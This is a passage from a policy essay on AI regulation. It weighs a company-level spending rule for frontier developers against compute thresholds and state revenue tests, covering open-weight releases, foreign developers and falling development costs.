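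The revenue test in the state laws on frontier models already bases regulation partly on the company. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer cannot avoid the test by moving its models into a subsidiary. But the test matters only once a developer has trained a model above the compute threshold, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company.

Spending is an imperfect guide to danger too. A retailer might spend $1 billion a year on software that predicts what customers will buy, without building anything that could help with a pathogen. Legislators could exclude the retailer by limiting the rule to companies that also develop general-purpose models near the frontier. But they would then have to define the frontier, which is part of the problem the company rule was meant to solve.

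A company rule also does not protect the call centre's staff, because their employer is not a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend it to replace the compute threshold as a way of deciding who owes the public special care, not to replace the ordinary laws on what people do with AI.

For models with open weights, the rule works until publication. A supervisor could check whether Halden's developer had tested the model without its safeguards, who at the company could veto the release, and whether anyone had overruled them. After publication, the rule still binds the developer but not the people who download and alter the model, most of whom spend almost nothing on research.

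A company that gives its models away may spend $1.2 billion on research and earn only $50 million. The states' revenue test would exempt it from their main duties, while a spending test would include it. If the company is foreign, an American regulator might be unable to verify either figure, and Americans could get the weights whatever the regulator decided.

The proposal benefits small developers most, but exempting them is also its main weakness. A start-up that builds a homework app on Halden would have no frontier duties, but neither would one that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Suppose a model with a certain ability costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, it would cost about $37 million, and a company far too small for the law to cover could build one.

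This risk is tolerable for now, since the newest abilities usually appear first in models from the few companies that the law would cover. A supervisor could learn from those companies' tests which abilities are dangerous before smaller developers catch up. It would then need some power over smaller developers whose models reach the same level, just as the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Without that power, a small company could release a dangerous ability without testing for it, a few years after a large company had to safeguard the same ability.
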